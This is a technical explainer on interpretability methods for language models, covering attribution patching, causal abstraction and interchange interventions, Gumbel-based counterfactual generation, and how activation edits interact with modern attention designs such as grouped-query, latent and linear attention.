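The left side is the effect of the patch. Estimating it for every site in the model takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The forward passes, one on each prompt, give the values, and the backward pass, a procedure normally used in training, gives the gradients.

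The estimate is exact where the output is linear in the patched value. In the previous section's example, the toy head's values changed from 4, 0 and 2 to 0, 0 and 2. The gradient with respect to the values is the attention pattern, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), so the estimate is 0.5 × (−4) = −2.0, which is the true effect. The estimate for the pattern, −0.5, is also correct. But the two estimates add up to −2.5, while copying both the values and the pattern changed the result by −1.5, because first-order estimates omit interactions between sites.

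### A saturated softmax

The estimate can fail badly for queries and keys because they pass through the softmax. Suppose a head attends to two positions with values 4 and 0. In the base run their scores are 8 and 0, so the first position has weight $A=e^8/(e^8+1)=0.9997$ and the result is 3.999. Patching the first position's key lowers its score to 0, so its weight falls to 0.5 and the result falls to 2, a change of −2.00.

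The gradient of the result with respect to that score is $4A(1-A)=0.0013$. Multiplying it by the score change of −8 gives an estimate of −0.011, less than one hundredth of the true effect. The softmax is almost flat at a weight so close to 1, and the gradient there does not reflect the steep drop further away. If the two runs swap roles, the gradient is 1 and the estimate is 8, four times the true effect.

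Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, correct this by computing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after it:

$$\hat I=\sum_j\big(A_{ij}^{\text{patched}}-A_{ij}\big)\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

In the example, the weight on the first position changes by −0.4997 and the gradient with respect to that weight is 4, so the estimate is −2.00. The correction for all queries and keys takes less compute in total than two forward passes.

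Their improved method, AtP\*, also deals with effects that nearly cancel. For example, a site might have a direct effect of 5 and an indirect effect of −4.5 through a later layer, for a total of 0.5. If the estimate makes the indirect effect 10% too strong, the total becomes 0.05, and the site looks unimportant. AtP\* therefore recomputes the estimates once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer's output set to zero, and averages their absolute values. When it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, the estimate is 5, the direct effect alone. This requires one extra backward pass per layer.

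Kramár and colleagues tested these estimates on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the most important sites with less compute than alternatives such as patching random groups of sites, and AtP\* did better still. They recommend ranking the sites by their estimates and then checking the top ones with real patches. This catches overestimates but can miss sites whose estimates are too low. They therefore also patch random subsets of the remaining sites, which gives a statistical upper bound on any effect the ranking missed.

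### How circuits found by estimates score

Li and Janson compared ranking connections by their individual estimates with ACDC and with a method that adjusts all connections together by gradient descent. On both of their GPT-2 small tasks, the joint method found circuits with lower loss at any given size. The individual estimates omit interactions between connections, which matter when a researcher replaces hundreds of connections at once.

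*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) evaluated name-completion circuits in GPT-2 small, including the original hand-made circuit and circuits found by ACDC, attribution patching and AtP\*. It scored them by the rescaled logit difference, clipped to between 0 and 1. Circuits of 3 to 13 heads scored between 0.959 and 0.972. The scores are grouped by circuit size, so we can't tell from them whether AtP\* found better circuits than plain attribution patching.

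The test was also lenient. Asiaee copied clean values into corrupted runs. The clean outputs of three name movers already reflect the effects of earlier heads, and those three heads alone scored 0.964.

In a separate experiment on a network that classifies handwritten digits, Asiaee kept the 256 of 512 hidden units that varied most. Asiaee then replaced some of these units' values with their values from another image, in both the full and the reduced network, and checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer. They agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of replacement, and 69% when the chance was 50%.

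## The network and its sampler as a causal model, 2021 to 2025

Asiaee's test of the digit classifier made the same swap in two networks and checked whether they still agreed. Causal abstraction, the theory behind such comparisons, defines when a simple algorithm correctly describes what happens inside a network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) developed the theory for interpretability research, and its 2025 version restates patching, ablation and steering in the theory's terms.

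A causal model here consists of variables and mechanisms. Each variable has a range of possible values, and its mechanism is the function that computes its value from the values of other variables. In a transformer, the variables are the input tokens, the sites and the logits, and the mechanisms are the network's operations. The model contains no randomness, so the input determines every other value. Researchers can use one variable per neuron, one per head, or divide the network in any other way.

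### Hard, soft and general interventions

A hard intervention fixes a variable $X$ at a constant $x$. A soft intervention replaces its mechanism $F_X$ with another function $G_X$. For the most general case, Geiger and colleagues use the noun "interventional", which means a rule that turns the old mechanism into a new one:

$$\text{hard: }F_X\to x\qquad\quad \text{soft: }F_X\to G_X\qquad\quad \text{interventional: }F_X\to \mathbb I(F_X)$$

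For example, the toy head's result at position 3 is 2.5 on the original text and 1 on the source text from the pattern-copying example, where the values are 0, 0 and 2.

| Intervention on the result | New mechanism | Original text | Source text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Weighted average of the values | 2.5 | 1 |
| Hard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft | Unweighted average of the values | 2 | 0.67 |
| Interventional | Old result plus 1 | 3.5 | 2 |

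Ablation with zero, a mean or an optimal constant is a hard intervention. So is a patch, because the copied value stays constant during the patched run. Asiaee's example of a soft intervention is replacing a group of units with an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). A steering vector is a fixed vector that a researcher adds to the residual stream to push the output in a chosen direction. Adding it is an interventional by these definitions, because the new value is the old one plus a constant.

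Whether an intervention is hard or soft depends on which variable the researcher treats as its target. Attention knockout sets an attention score to minus infinity, which is a hard intervention on that score. It is a soft intervention on the attention weights, because they are still computed by a softmax, but over fewer positions.

When we edit a single model once, we could also treat the edit as a soft intervention by writing out the transformed mechanism in full. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, $Y$ is true when $X>5$. Replacing this rule with $X\le5$ produces the same model as negating it. But if we repeat each edit, the second replacement changes nothing, while the second negation restores the original rule.

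### Why overlapping features need the general kind

Hard and soft interventions replace a variable's entire mechanism, which causes trouble when one variable holds parts of several quantities. Suppose a network stores $p$ and $q$ in two neurons as $n_1=p+q$ and $n_2=p-q$. If $p=3$ and $q=3$, the neurons are 6 and 0. To change $p$ to 9 and keep $q$, a researcher has to set them to 12 and 6. If $q=5$ instead, the right values are 14 and 4, so no pair of constants works for both texts. The edit has to recover $q$ from the old values:

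$$n_1'=9+\frac{n_1-n_2}{2},\qquad n_2'=9-\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}$$

This edit could be written as a soft intervention on the two neurons, but a later soft intervention that set $q$ would replace the same two mechanisms and erase the change to $p$. The two edits can be combined if they are written as interventionals, because each one modifies the existing mechanisms and changes only $p$ or only $q$.

Many interventionals do not isolate a feature, so Geiger and colleagues add two conditions taken from hard interventions. Edits to different features must give the same result in either order, and a second edit to the same feature must override the first. Setting $p$ and setting $q$ meet both conditions, but adding a steering vector fails the second because adding it twice doubles the shift. Geiger and colleagues define features as any variables that meet these conditions after a reversible change of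 coordinates. This change can be nonlinear, so the definition does not assume that every feature is a direction.

### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Geiger and colleagues treat "interchange intervention" as a synonym for activation patching, which copies values from a source run into a base run. In their theory, the researcher also makes the corresponding swap in an algorithm and compares its output with the network's.

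An alignment specifies which swaps correspond. It assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of sites, with no site in two groups, and a map from the group's activations to the variable's value. Sites outside every group have no counterpart in the algorithm. Let $\tau$ translate the network's state into the algorithm's variables, and let $\omega$ translate interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every aligned intervention $i$,

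$$\tau\big(\text{network under } i\big)=\text{algorithm under }\omega(i)$$

To build the map for an intermediate variable, a researcher runs the network on every input and labels the activations with the value the algorithm computes for that input. If two inputs give the same activations but different labels, the alignment fails.

An algorithm can add three digits $x$, $y$ and $z$ by computing $S=x+y$ and then $S+z$. The three networks below always give the right sum, and the alignment assigns $S$ to neuron $n_1$. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). With $S$ from the source and $z$ from the base, the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

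| Network | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | Output | Output after the swap | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x+y$ | $z$ | $n_1+n_2$ | 12 | 100% |
| B | $x$ | $y+z$ | $n_1+n_2$ | 9 | 10% |
| C | $x+y+z$ | $x+y-z$ | $n_1$ | 15 | 10% |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of all pairs of base $b$ and source $s$ for which the two outputs agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{b,s}\mathbf 1\big[\text{algorithm}(b;\,S\leftarrow S(s))=\text{network}(b;\,n_1\leftarrow n_1(s))\big]$$

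Here $N$ is the number of possible inputs. Network B matches only if both inputs have the same $y$, which happens for one pair in ten, and network C matches only if they have the same $z$. All three networks have perfect ordinary accuracy, which is the special case where the base and source inputs are identical.

Network C computes $S$ but spreads it over both neurons, with $p=S$ and $q=z$. Setting $p$ to 9 with the formula above changes the neurons from 6 and 0 to 12 and 6, and the output correctly becomes 12. Swapping $p$ instead of $n_1$ raises the accuracy to 100%. Distributed alignment search, a method from 2023, learns coordinates like $p$ and $q$ from data.

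### What an accuracy score means

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give a small example of a network that is always right for partly the wrong reason. It outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are true, written as 1. Its two neurons are

$$n_1=0.45x_1+0.05x_2,\qquad n_2=0.05x_1+0.5x_2$$

and the output is "true" if their sum is more than 1. In the matching algorithm, one variable holds $x_1$ and the other holds $x_2$. If $n_1$ comes from the input (1, 0) and $n_2$ from (0, 1), the algorithm outputs "true", but the neurons sum to only 0.95. The network needs the small contribution that each input makes to the other neuron. Six of the 32 possible tests fail, so the accuracy is 81.25%. That score is less impressive than it looks, because a network that always outputs "false" would get 75%.

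The 2022 paper also used such tests for training by adjusting the weights until the network's output after a swap matched the algorithm's. In this example, one update raised accuracy to 100%.

A score also depends on which swaps the researcher samples, as the falling agreement in Asiaee's experiment showed. In the general definition by Geiger and colleagues, the researcher chooses the distribution of interventions, the similarity measure, which could be the logit difference or KL divergence, and the way to average. Testing every case is practical only for small tasks. One of their examples has four input variables with three possible values each, which gives 81 possible inputs but 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources.

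Interchange interventions test more than ablation does. Ablating $n_1$ in network B would show that the network uses $n_1$, but not that $n_1$ holds $x$ rather than $x+y$. Causal scrubbing uses the proposed algorithm only to select source inputs. It never changes a value in the algorithm, so it does not test whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

If a site has the same value on every input, an interchange there never changes anything, but steering, which adds a vector at the site, may still change the output. Geiger and colleagues therefore warn that steering may reveal how to control a network without revealing how it computes its answers.

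### Path patching as a recursive interchange

Path patching fits the same framework if the value a researcher inserts can itself come from an edited run. Let $H$ be the sender, $R$ the receiver and $F$ the frozen components other than $R$. On base $b$ and source $s$, the method makes two interventions in turn:

$$i=\{H\leftarrow H(s),\ F\leftarrow F(b)\},\qquad j=\{R\leftarrow R(b\mid i)\}$$

Here $R(b\mid i)$ is the receiver's value in the run edited by $i$. Geiger and colleagues call $j$ a recursive interchange intervention.

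The two-layer toy model shows why an ordinary interchange is not enough. The second head's values at the three positions are 20, 8 and 12 in the base run and all 0 in the source run. They are 4, 0 and 2 when the first head's output comes from the source run and everything else comes from the base run. Neither prompt produces these values on its own, so no single copy from a source run could supply them. Inserting them lowers the logit difference from 17.5 to 5, as in the earlier experiment.

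### Adding the sampler

So far the causal model ends at the next-token distribution. Generated text also depends on random draws, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, include these by treating the randomness as a separate set of input variables. They use the Gumbel-max trick, which adds independent noise $g_v$ to every logit $z_v$ and picks the token with the highest total:

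$$x_t=\arg\max_{v\in V}\,(z_v+g_v),\qquad P(g_v\le a)=\exp(-e^{-a})$$

The distribution on the right is the standard Gumbel distribution. To check that token $v$ wins with its softmax probability, suppose its total is $a$. Every other token $w$ must then have a total below $a$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{z_w-a})$. Multiplying these probabilities by the density of $v$'s own total and integrating over $a$ gives

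$$P(x_t=v)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{z_v-a}\prod_{w\in V}\exp(-e^{z_w-a})\,da=e^{z_v}\int_0^\infty e^{-Zt}\,dt=\frac{e^{z_v}}{Z}$$

where $Z=\sum_w e^{z_w}$ and $t=e^{-a}$. The probabilities are the same as before, but each token is now a deterministic function of the logits and the noise. Top-k sampling, which excludes all but the $k$ likeliest tokens, fits too, because a researcher can treat the exclusion as part of the network.

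### Interventions and counterfactuals

Including the sampler's noise in the causal model makes it possible to distinguish interventions from counterfactuals. An intervention edits the model, and new samples show what the edited model generates. A counterfactual is what a particular text would have been if the model had been different when it generated that text, so computing it requires reusing the same noise. The distinction doesn't arise for a single forward pass, because the network itself has no randomness.

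In the example from the first section, "Paris", "Rome" and "the" have logits of 1, 3 and 2, and intervention A adds 2 to the logit of "Paris". Suppose the unchanged model generated "Rome". More than one value of the sampler's noise could have led to this outcome.

| Noise (Paris, Rome, the) | Totals before A | Token | Totals after A | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.4, 3.9, 2.1 | Rome | 3.4, 3.9, 2.1 | Rome |
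| 1.5, 0.2, −0.4 | 2.5, 3.2, 1.6 | Rome | 4.5, 3.2, 1.6 | Paris |

Across all noise values for which the unchanged model produces "Rome", the counterfactual token is "Paris" 37% of the time and "Rome" 63% of the time. New samples from the edited model are "Paris" 42% of the time, "Rome" 42% and "the" 16%. The counterfactual is never "the", because A does not raise the probability of "the" relative to "Rome". Averaging the counterfactuals over all tokens the unchanged model might have generated, weighted by their probabilities, gives the same 42%, 42% and 16% as new sampling.

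Since the noise behind an existing text is unknown, Ravfogel and colleagues sample noise that is consistent with it. For each position, they

1. draw the winning token's total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log Z$,
2. draw every other token's total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by its own logit, cut off at the winner's total, and
3. subtract the logits, which leaves the noise.

They then run the edited model with this noise and draw new noise if the new text continues past the end of the old one.

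The counterfactual depends on the assumed sampler. Another way to sample is to lay the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and pick the token where one random number falls. In the order "Paris", "Rome", "the", the number 0.8 gives "the" before intervention A and "Rome" after it, although A raised only the probability of "Paris". A different order would give different counterfactuals but the same probabilities, so we cannot tell from any amount of generated text which counterfactual is right. Ravfogel and colleagues justify their choice of sampler with a classic model from psychology, in which each option's score is a constant plus independent noise from one shared distribution. With more than two options, only Gumbel noise then produces the softmax. They acknowledge that other reasonable samplers exist.

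### How far narrow edits spread

Sampling the original and edited models with the same noise makes an edit's side effects measurable. Two independent samples from one model usually differ, but the same model with the same noise produces the same text, so any difference comes from the edit. Ravfogel and colleagues used this to test several supposedly narrow edits to GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B. With MEMIT, which overwrites facts by changing feed-forward weights, they changed the Louvre's location to Rome in one copy of GPT-2 XL and the koala's habitat to New Zealand in another. Other edits steered activations towards honesty or changed how the models represent gender. They also compared Llama 3 with its instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow instructions.

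For each pair of original and edited models, they took the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences and had the original model continue each by up to 25 tokens. These texts had little to do with the edits, so a precise edit should not have changed them. MEMIT had the smallest side effects, but it still changed the texts by 10% to 15% in normalised edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Of five randomly chosen examples from the koala edit, four were unchanged. In the fifth, a species native to Mexico and Central America became native to Switzerland and Italy. In an example from instruction tuning, an Egyptian weightlifter became a squash player.

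A large distance may come from one small early change, so the distances don't directly measure how much the edit changed each next-token distribution. If an edit has a 1% chance of changing each token, it has a 22% chance of changing at least one of 25, and every later token then has a different context. The noise is also fixed by position, so inserting one word pairs every later word with different noise.

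On relevant text, the Louvre edit was incomplete and also changed details other than the museum's location. Ravfogel and colleagues collected 75 sentences from the original model that mentioned both the Louvre and Paris. After the edit, 54.6% of the counterfactual versions placed the museum in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. In one sentence, the museum's founding moved from Paris in 1308 to Rome in 1108, with a pope as the new founder.

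### The objection from agents

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) object in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that matching tokens is the wrong goal when a model's text stands for an action. Recovered noise always favours the token that the model originally produced. In the example above, it raised the probability of "Rome" after intervention A from 42% to 63%. Favouring the original token makes sense only if it means the same thing with and without the intervention.

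In their example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual situation it meets a lion, and option 2 is now to face the animal. The noise recovered from the original choice favours option 2 again, even though that choice was cautious. If the new situation offers more options than the old one, the noise for the additional options is undefined.

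Pona and colleagues therefore add a variable for the meaning of an action, such as whether it is cautious. They recover noise for this variable instead of for the tokens, infer its value in the new situation, and choose an action that fits that value. The method needs only samples from the model, not its logits. They tested it on 250 short biographies from GPT-2 XL with gender steering, using a classifier to identify the person's profession. The most probable profession changed in 4% of cases, compared with 40% for token-level counterfactuals. When they replaced a word of the prompt in a test on Reddit comments, the main emotion changed in 2% of cases, compared with 32% for the token-level method.

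These scores partly follow from the method's design, which preserves the property the test measures. The two kinds of counterfactual suit different purposes. Someone predicting what a cautious agent would do elsewhere needs a counterfactual that preserves the agent's caution. But a researcher who wants to know whether gender steering also changes professions can't use a method that holds professions steady, because that would hide the side effect.

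### How an edit persists through the cache

In the experiments on generated text, the edit stayed in place for the whole generation. A researcher can also edit an activation at only one step, but the effect may continue after that step. Text-generation software stores the keys and values of earlier positions in a cache, so each step processes only the newest token. Without an edit, the causal mask ensures that the cached keys and values match those from a full rerun, apart from rounding error.

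Suppose a researcher changes the residual vector at position $t$ after layer $l$. The model computes that position's keys and values in layers $l+1$ to $L$ from the changed vector and stores them. Every later token can attend to them, even after the editing stops. In a 12-layer model, an edit after layer 5 affects the stored keys and values of seven layers. An edit after the last layer affects none, so it can influence later text only by changing the sampled token.

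In an earlier example, adding $(0,0,1)^\top$ to the vector at position 1 raised the toy head's result at position 3 from 2.5 to 3.5. The same happens during generation if the software caches the edited value. If the software instead reprocesses the whole text at position 3 without the edit, the result is 2.5 again, even though the tokens are the same. "Steering for one step" can therefore describe two different experiments, so researchers have to report whether the edited keys and values stayed in the cache.

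The causal model of Ravfogel and colleagues has no variables for the key-value cache, because it computes the logits at each step from the preceding tokens and the language model's parameters. This is enough to represent a permanent edit to the weights, which applies at every step. To represent a temporary edit, the causal model needs a separate variable for each layer's keys and values at each position, with connections to all later positions.

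A researcher can use those variables to separate the two routes by which a one-step edit affects later text. They can measure the effect through keys and values by keeping the edited cache but forcing the model to continue from the original token. They can measure the effect through the text by keeping the newly sampled token but rebuilding the cache without the edit. As with other direct and indirect effects, the two need not add up to the total.

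## Heads that share keys or rotate queries, 2023 to 2026

The cache of keys and values grows with every token, so long texts need a lot of memory. Many changes to attention since 2023 aim to shrink this cache, and they also change which variables a researcher can edit. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen et al., 2026) surveyed designs up to 22 September 2026 and found no single standard. Eleven leading open-weight models still differed in their attention mechanisms. Across 59 releases from 14 model families, mixing layer types within a model became more common.

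| Design | What it changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary positions | Queries and keys rotate by an angle that depends on their position | Llama, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek |
| Grouped queries | Several query heads share one set of keys and values | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 |
| Latent attention | All heads compute keys and values from one compressed vector | DeepSeek-V2, DeepSeek-V3 |
| Full and sliding-window layers | Some layers attend only to recent tokens | MiMo |
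| Softmax and linear layers | Some layers replace the attention pattern with a running summary | Qwen 3.5, MiniMax-M1 |

One model can combine several of these designs. *HydraHead* describes grouped queries as the predominant choice in current models. The 2026 survey also found that some models reuse one layer's stored information in later layers. Editing a stored key in such a model can directly change attention in several layers.

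### Rotary positions

Instead of adding a position vector to each token embedding, as GPT-2 does, rotary position encoding divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair. At position $i$, pair $m$ turns by the angle $i\varphi_m$, where $\varphi_m=10000^{-2(m-1)/d_k}$ in the original version. If $R_i$ is the matrix that performs all these rotations, the score is

$$s_{ij}=\frac{(R_iW_Qx_i)^\top(R_jW_Kx_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}=\frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i}W_Kx_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

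The two rotations combine into one, $R_i^\top R_j=R_{j-i}$, so only the distance between the positions matters. A head therefore has a separate QK map, $W_Q^\top R_{j-i}W_K$, for every distance. Its OV map is the same at every distance because values do not rotate. With $d_k=128$, the fastest pair of coordinates completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 54,000.

Suppose a head has a single coordinate pair that rotates 60 degrees per position. Before rotation, the query at position 3 is $(1,0)^\top$ and all three keys are $(2\ln2,0)^\top$. If we omit the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the scores for positions 1, 2 and 3 are $-\ln2$, $\ln2$ and $2\ln2$, which give weights of 0.08, 0.31 and 0.62. Without the rotation, the three keys would get equal weights.

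These keys could come entirely from a key bias $b_K$. Such a bias has no effect on the attention pattern without rotation, but with rotary positions it adds $q_i^\top R_{j-i}b_K$ to the unscaled score. This term varies with $j$, so it can change the pattern.

Rotation also gives researchers two sites at which to intervene on each query and key, one before the rotation and one after. In the example, copying the key from position 1 to position 2 before rotation changes nothing, because the keys are equal. Copying it after rotation also carries over the angle for position 1, so the score at position 2 falls from $\ln2$ to $-\ln2$ and the weights become 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The two sites are interchangeable when a researcher copies a whole vector between runs at the same position, but not when the prompts have different lengths and the matching words sit at different positions.

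### Grouped queries

In grouped-query attention, $H$ query heads share $G$ sets of keys and values. If head $h$ belongs to group $g(h)$, its score and result vector are

$$s_{ij}^h=\frac{(q_i^h)^\top k_j^{g(h)}}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad r_i^h=\sum_jA_{ij}^h\,v_j^{g(h)}$$

Each head still has its own queries, attention pattern, result vector and block of the output matrix, so it has its own QK and OV maps, although heads in the same group share $W_K$ and $W_V$. Wessel lists 8 query heads and 4 key–value heads for Gemma 2 2B, and 32 and 8 for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. Patching one key in Llama 3.1 8B therefore changes the scores of the four heads that share it.

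For example, if a second head has the same keys and values as the toy head but twice the query, its weights at position 3 are (0.67, 0.17, 0.17) and its result is 3.

| Edit | Toy head's result | Partner's result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Shared key at position 1 set to 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Shared value at position 1 set to 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Toy head's query set to 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Toy head's result set to 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

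Software can hide the sharing of keys and values between heads. Wessel notes that TransformerLens creates a separate copy of the key and value matrices for every query head, so that heads have the same numbering in all models. If the software also computes a separate key for each head, a researcher can edit the toy head's copy without affecting the partner head. This experiment is well defined, but it differs from editing the key that the two heads share in the original model.

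### One compressed vector for all heads

DeepSeek-V2 introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses the information for all heads into one vector per token, the latent vector $c_j$. Each head then computes its own keys and values from it:

$$c_j=\mathrm{Norm}(W_Dx_j),\qquad v_j^h=W_{UV}^hc_j$$
$$s_{ij}^h\ \propto\ (q_i^h)^\top W_{UK}^hc_j+(\tilde q_i^h)^\top R_{j-i}\,\tilde k_j$$

The first term of the score compares content. The second uses a separate short query $\tilde q_i^h$ and short key $\tilde k_j$, which come from the residual vector and rotate with position. According to *NVFP4-MLA* (2026), a paper on storing this cache in fewer bits, each token has a latent vector of 512 numbers and a rotary key of 64 numbers that all heads share.

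Keeping the rotation out of the content term saves computation, because a program can multiply the query by $W_{UK}^h$ once and compare the product with every $c_j$. A rotation between the query and $W_{UK}^h$ would require a different product for every distance. The program can also average the latent vectors before applying $W_{UV}^h$. An efficient program may therefore never compute an individual head's content keys or values, and a researcher who wants to edit them needs a slower version that does.

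Patching $c_j$ changes the content keys and the values of every head at position $j$, but not the rotary key. Patching the residual vector before attention changes all three. So if patching $c_j$ has no effect, information about position $j$ may still reach the scores through the rotary key.

S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, examined what the latent vector contains. They trained a 24-layer model with 114 million parameters on web text, code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on simple stories. The model compresses the 512 coordinates of the residual vector into a latent vector of 128. They trained linear probes to predict properties of each token from either vector. The table shows the probes' accuracy at layer 12.

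| Property | Latent vector | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the token is a character | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Part of speech | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| Token identity | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| Position, in 16 ranges | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Next token | 19.7% | 40.1% |

The probes support a weaker claim than S and colleagues' conclusion that the latent vector keeps content and discards position. The probe on the latent vector identified the correct one of 16 position ranges 21.7% of the time, more than three times the 6.25% expected from guessing, while the probe on the residual stream scored only 37.2%. The result for characters is also hard to interpret without knowing how often a probe would be right if it always answered "no".

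S and colleagues detected five induction heads, all in layer 12. They suggest that the shared vector forces such heads into the same layer, but they did not train an ordinary model for comparison, and the heads' induction scores were only 0.19 to 0.25.

They also ranked layers by importance. To do this, they added noise to early tokens, measured how much each layer's latent vector changed, and multiplied that change by the drop in the correct answer's probability. Layer 15 ranked first. Within one trial, the drop is the same for every layer, so the method can't show which layer's change caused it. S and colleagues call the measure correlational. Causal tracing could separate the layers' effects by restoring the latent vector in one layer at a time.

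### Changes to scores and outputs

Some models normalise queries and keys before comparing them. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 rescale each vector to a fixed size and then multiply each coordinate by a learned scale. Doubling a key after this step doubles its scores, but doubling it before has no effect. The score is then the QK map's output divided by two numbers that depend on the text, one for the query and one for the key.

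Gemma 2 soft-caps its attention scores at 50, using the same kind of function that Gemma 4 applies to its logits. If a researcher knocks out attention by setting a score to minus infinity before the cap, the cap turns it into −50, and the blocked position keeps a small positive weight. The knockout should therefore be applied after the cap.

Gated attention multiplies the result vector by a gate $g_i$ that the model computes from the query position, so the head output becomes $W_O(g_i\odot r_i)$. The gate, the result vector and their product are separate sites, as with gated neurons. The matrix that maps an attended residual vector to the head output is $W_O\,\mathrm{diag}(g_i)\,W_V$, which changes with the text.

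In *HydraHead*, Tan and colleagues use such a gate partly to reduce attention sinks. A sink is a token, usually the first, that receives much of a head's attention although the head copies little from it. BERT's separator token is an example. Sinks can distort knockout experiments. Suppose a head gives weight 0.9 to a sink with value 0 and weight 0.1 to a word with value 4, so the result is 0.4. Blocking the sink before the softmax moves all the weight to the word and raises the result to 4, even though the sink contributed nothing. Zeroing the sink's weight after the softmax leaves the result at 0.4.

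OpenAI's gpt-oss models build a sink into the softmax by adding a learned constant to its denominator. If that constant were 1 in the toy head, the weights at position 3 would be (0.4, 0.2, 0.2) and the result would be 2.0 instead of 2.5. These weights would sum to 0.8, so attention weights in these models do not sum to one as they usually do.

### Layers without a softmax

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a matrix $S_t$ of fixed size, called the state. At each token, the layer adds a new key–value product to the state and reads from it with the query:

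$$S_t=S_{t-1}+k_tv_t^\top,\qquad y_t=S_t^\top q_t=\sum_{j\le t}(k_j^\top q_t)\,v_j$$

The sum on the right still has one term per position, so a researcher can block a position by leaving out its term. No softmax redistributes the weight. Most recent versions also erase old information, which makes the contributions of different positions harder to separate. Gated DeltaNet, a version that some hybrid models use, has the update

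$$S_t=\alpha_t\,(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)\,S_{t-1}+\beta_tk_tv_t^\top$$

$\alpha_t$ controls how much of the old state is kept, and $\beta_t$ controls how strong the update is. The factor in brackets reduces what the state already stores under the key $k_t$.

If the state is a single number and every query, key, $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ equals 1, a value of 4 at position 1 makes the state 4. A value of 2 at position 2 replaces it, so the output is 2. If a researcher removes only the new value at position 2, the output is 0, because position 2 still erases the old one. If the researcher skips the whole update, the output is 4. Both edits remove the value written at position 2, but only the second also removes the erasure, so they measure different effects. Neither is exactly equivalent to blocking one link in a softmax layer.

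*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) deals with a related problem in Mamba, a language model that carries information forward in a state instead of using attention. A convolution mixes each token with its neighbours, and a nonlinearity transforms the mixture before it reaches the state. Sharma and colleagues found it difficult to remove what one chosen token had passed to another, so they replaced the chosen token's input to the convolution with an average over 10,000 Wikipedia tokens. This blocks the chosen token's information from reaching any later token through that layer.

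Sharma and colleagues applied this edit to windows of 10 layers in Mamba-2.8B, using 700 facts. Blocking the words outside the subject reduced the correct answer's probability by up to 50% in the early middle layers. Blocking the subject had its largest effects in the earliest layers and in layers 43 to 48. Geva and colleagues found a similar order in GPT models, with the relation before the subject. But Sharma and colleagues' edit also changes every token between the subject and the end of the prompt, so it can't show what the last position receives directly.

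Activation patching transferred to Mamba more easily because it only requires replacing a vector. When the subject was swapped between prompts, patching the residual stream had strong effects at the subject's last token in early and middle layers and at the end of the prompt in later layers, as in transformers.

### Equivalent coordinates inside a head

A head's queries and keys affect the model only through their dot products, which leaves their coordinates partly arbitrary. Let $B$ be any invertible $d_k\times d_k$ matrix, and replace the weights as follows:

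$$W_Q\to BW_Q,\qquad W_K\to B^{-\top}W_K$$

Here $B^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse. Every dot product stays the same:

$$(Bq_i)^\top(B^{-\top}k_j)=q_i^\top B^\top B^{-\top}k_j=q_i^\top k_j$$

Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, shows that the query and key biases must change in the same way as their weights, with $b_Q$ multiplied by $B$ and $b_K$ by $B^{-\top}$. Similarly, replacing $W_V$ with $CW_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_OC^{-1}$ leaves the head output unchanged for any invertible $C$.

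The QK and OV maps from 2021 do not change under these replacements, but single coordinates do. For example, let $q=(3,1)^\top$ and $k=(2,-4)^\top$, whose dot product is 2, and choose

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B^{-\top}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The new vectors are $(4,1)^\top$ and $(2,-6)^\top$, and their dot product is still 2. Setting the second query coordinate to zero changes the dot product to 6 in the original model and 8 in the rewritten one, even though the two models compute the same function. Zeroing the whole query, or copying in a whole query from another run of the same model, gives the same result in both.

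In a standard head, $d_k^2$ of the $2d_kd$ degrees of freedom in the query and key matrices have no effect on the head's function. For the 2017 base model, that is 4,096 out of 65,536. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, list only rotations and reflections for queries and keys, because they apply the same matrix to both. Applying the inverse transpose to the keys instead allows any invertible matrix, which accounts for all $d_k^2$ degrees of freedom.

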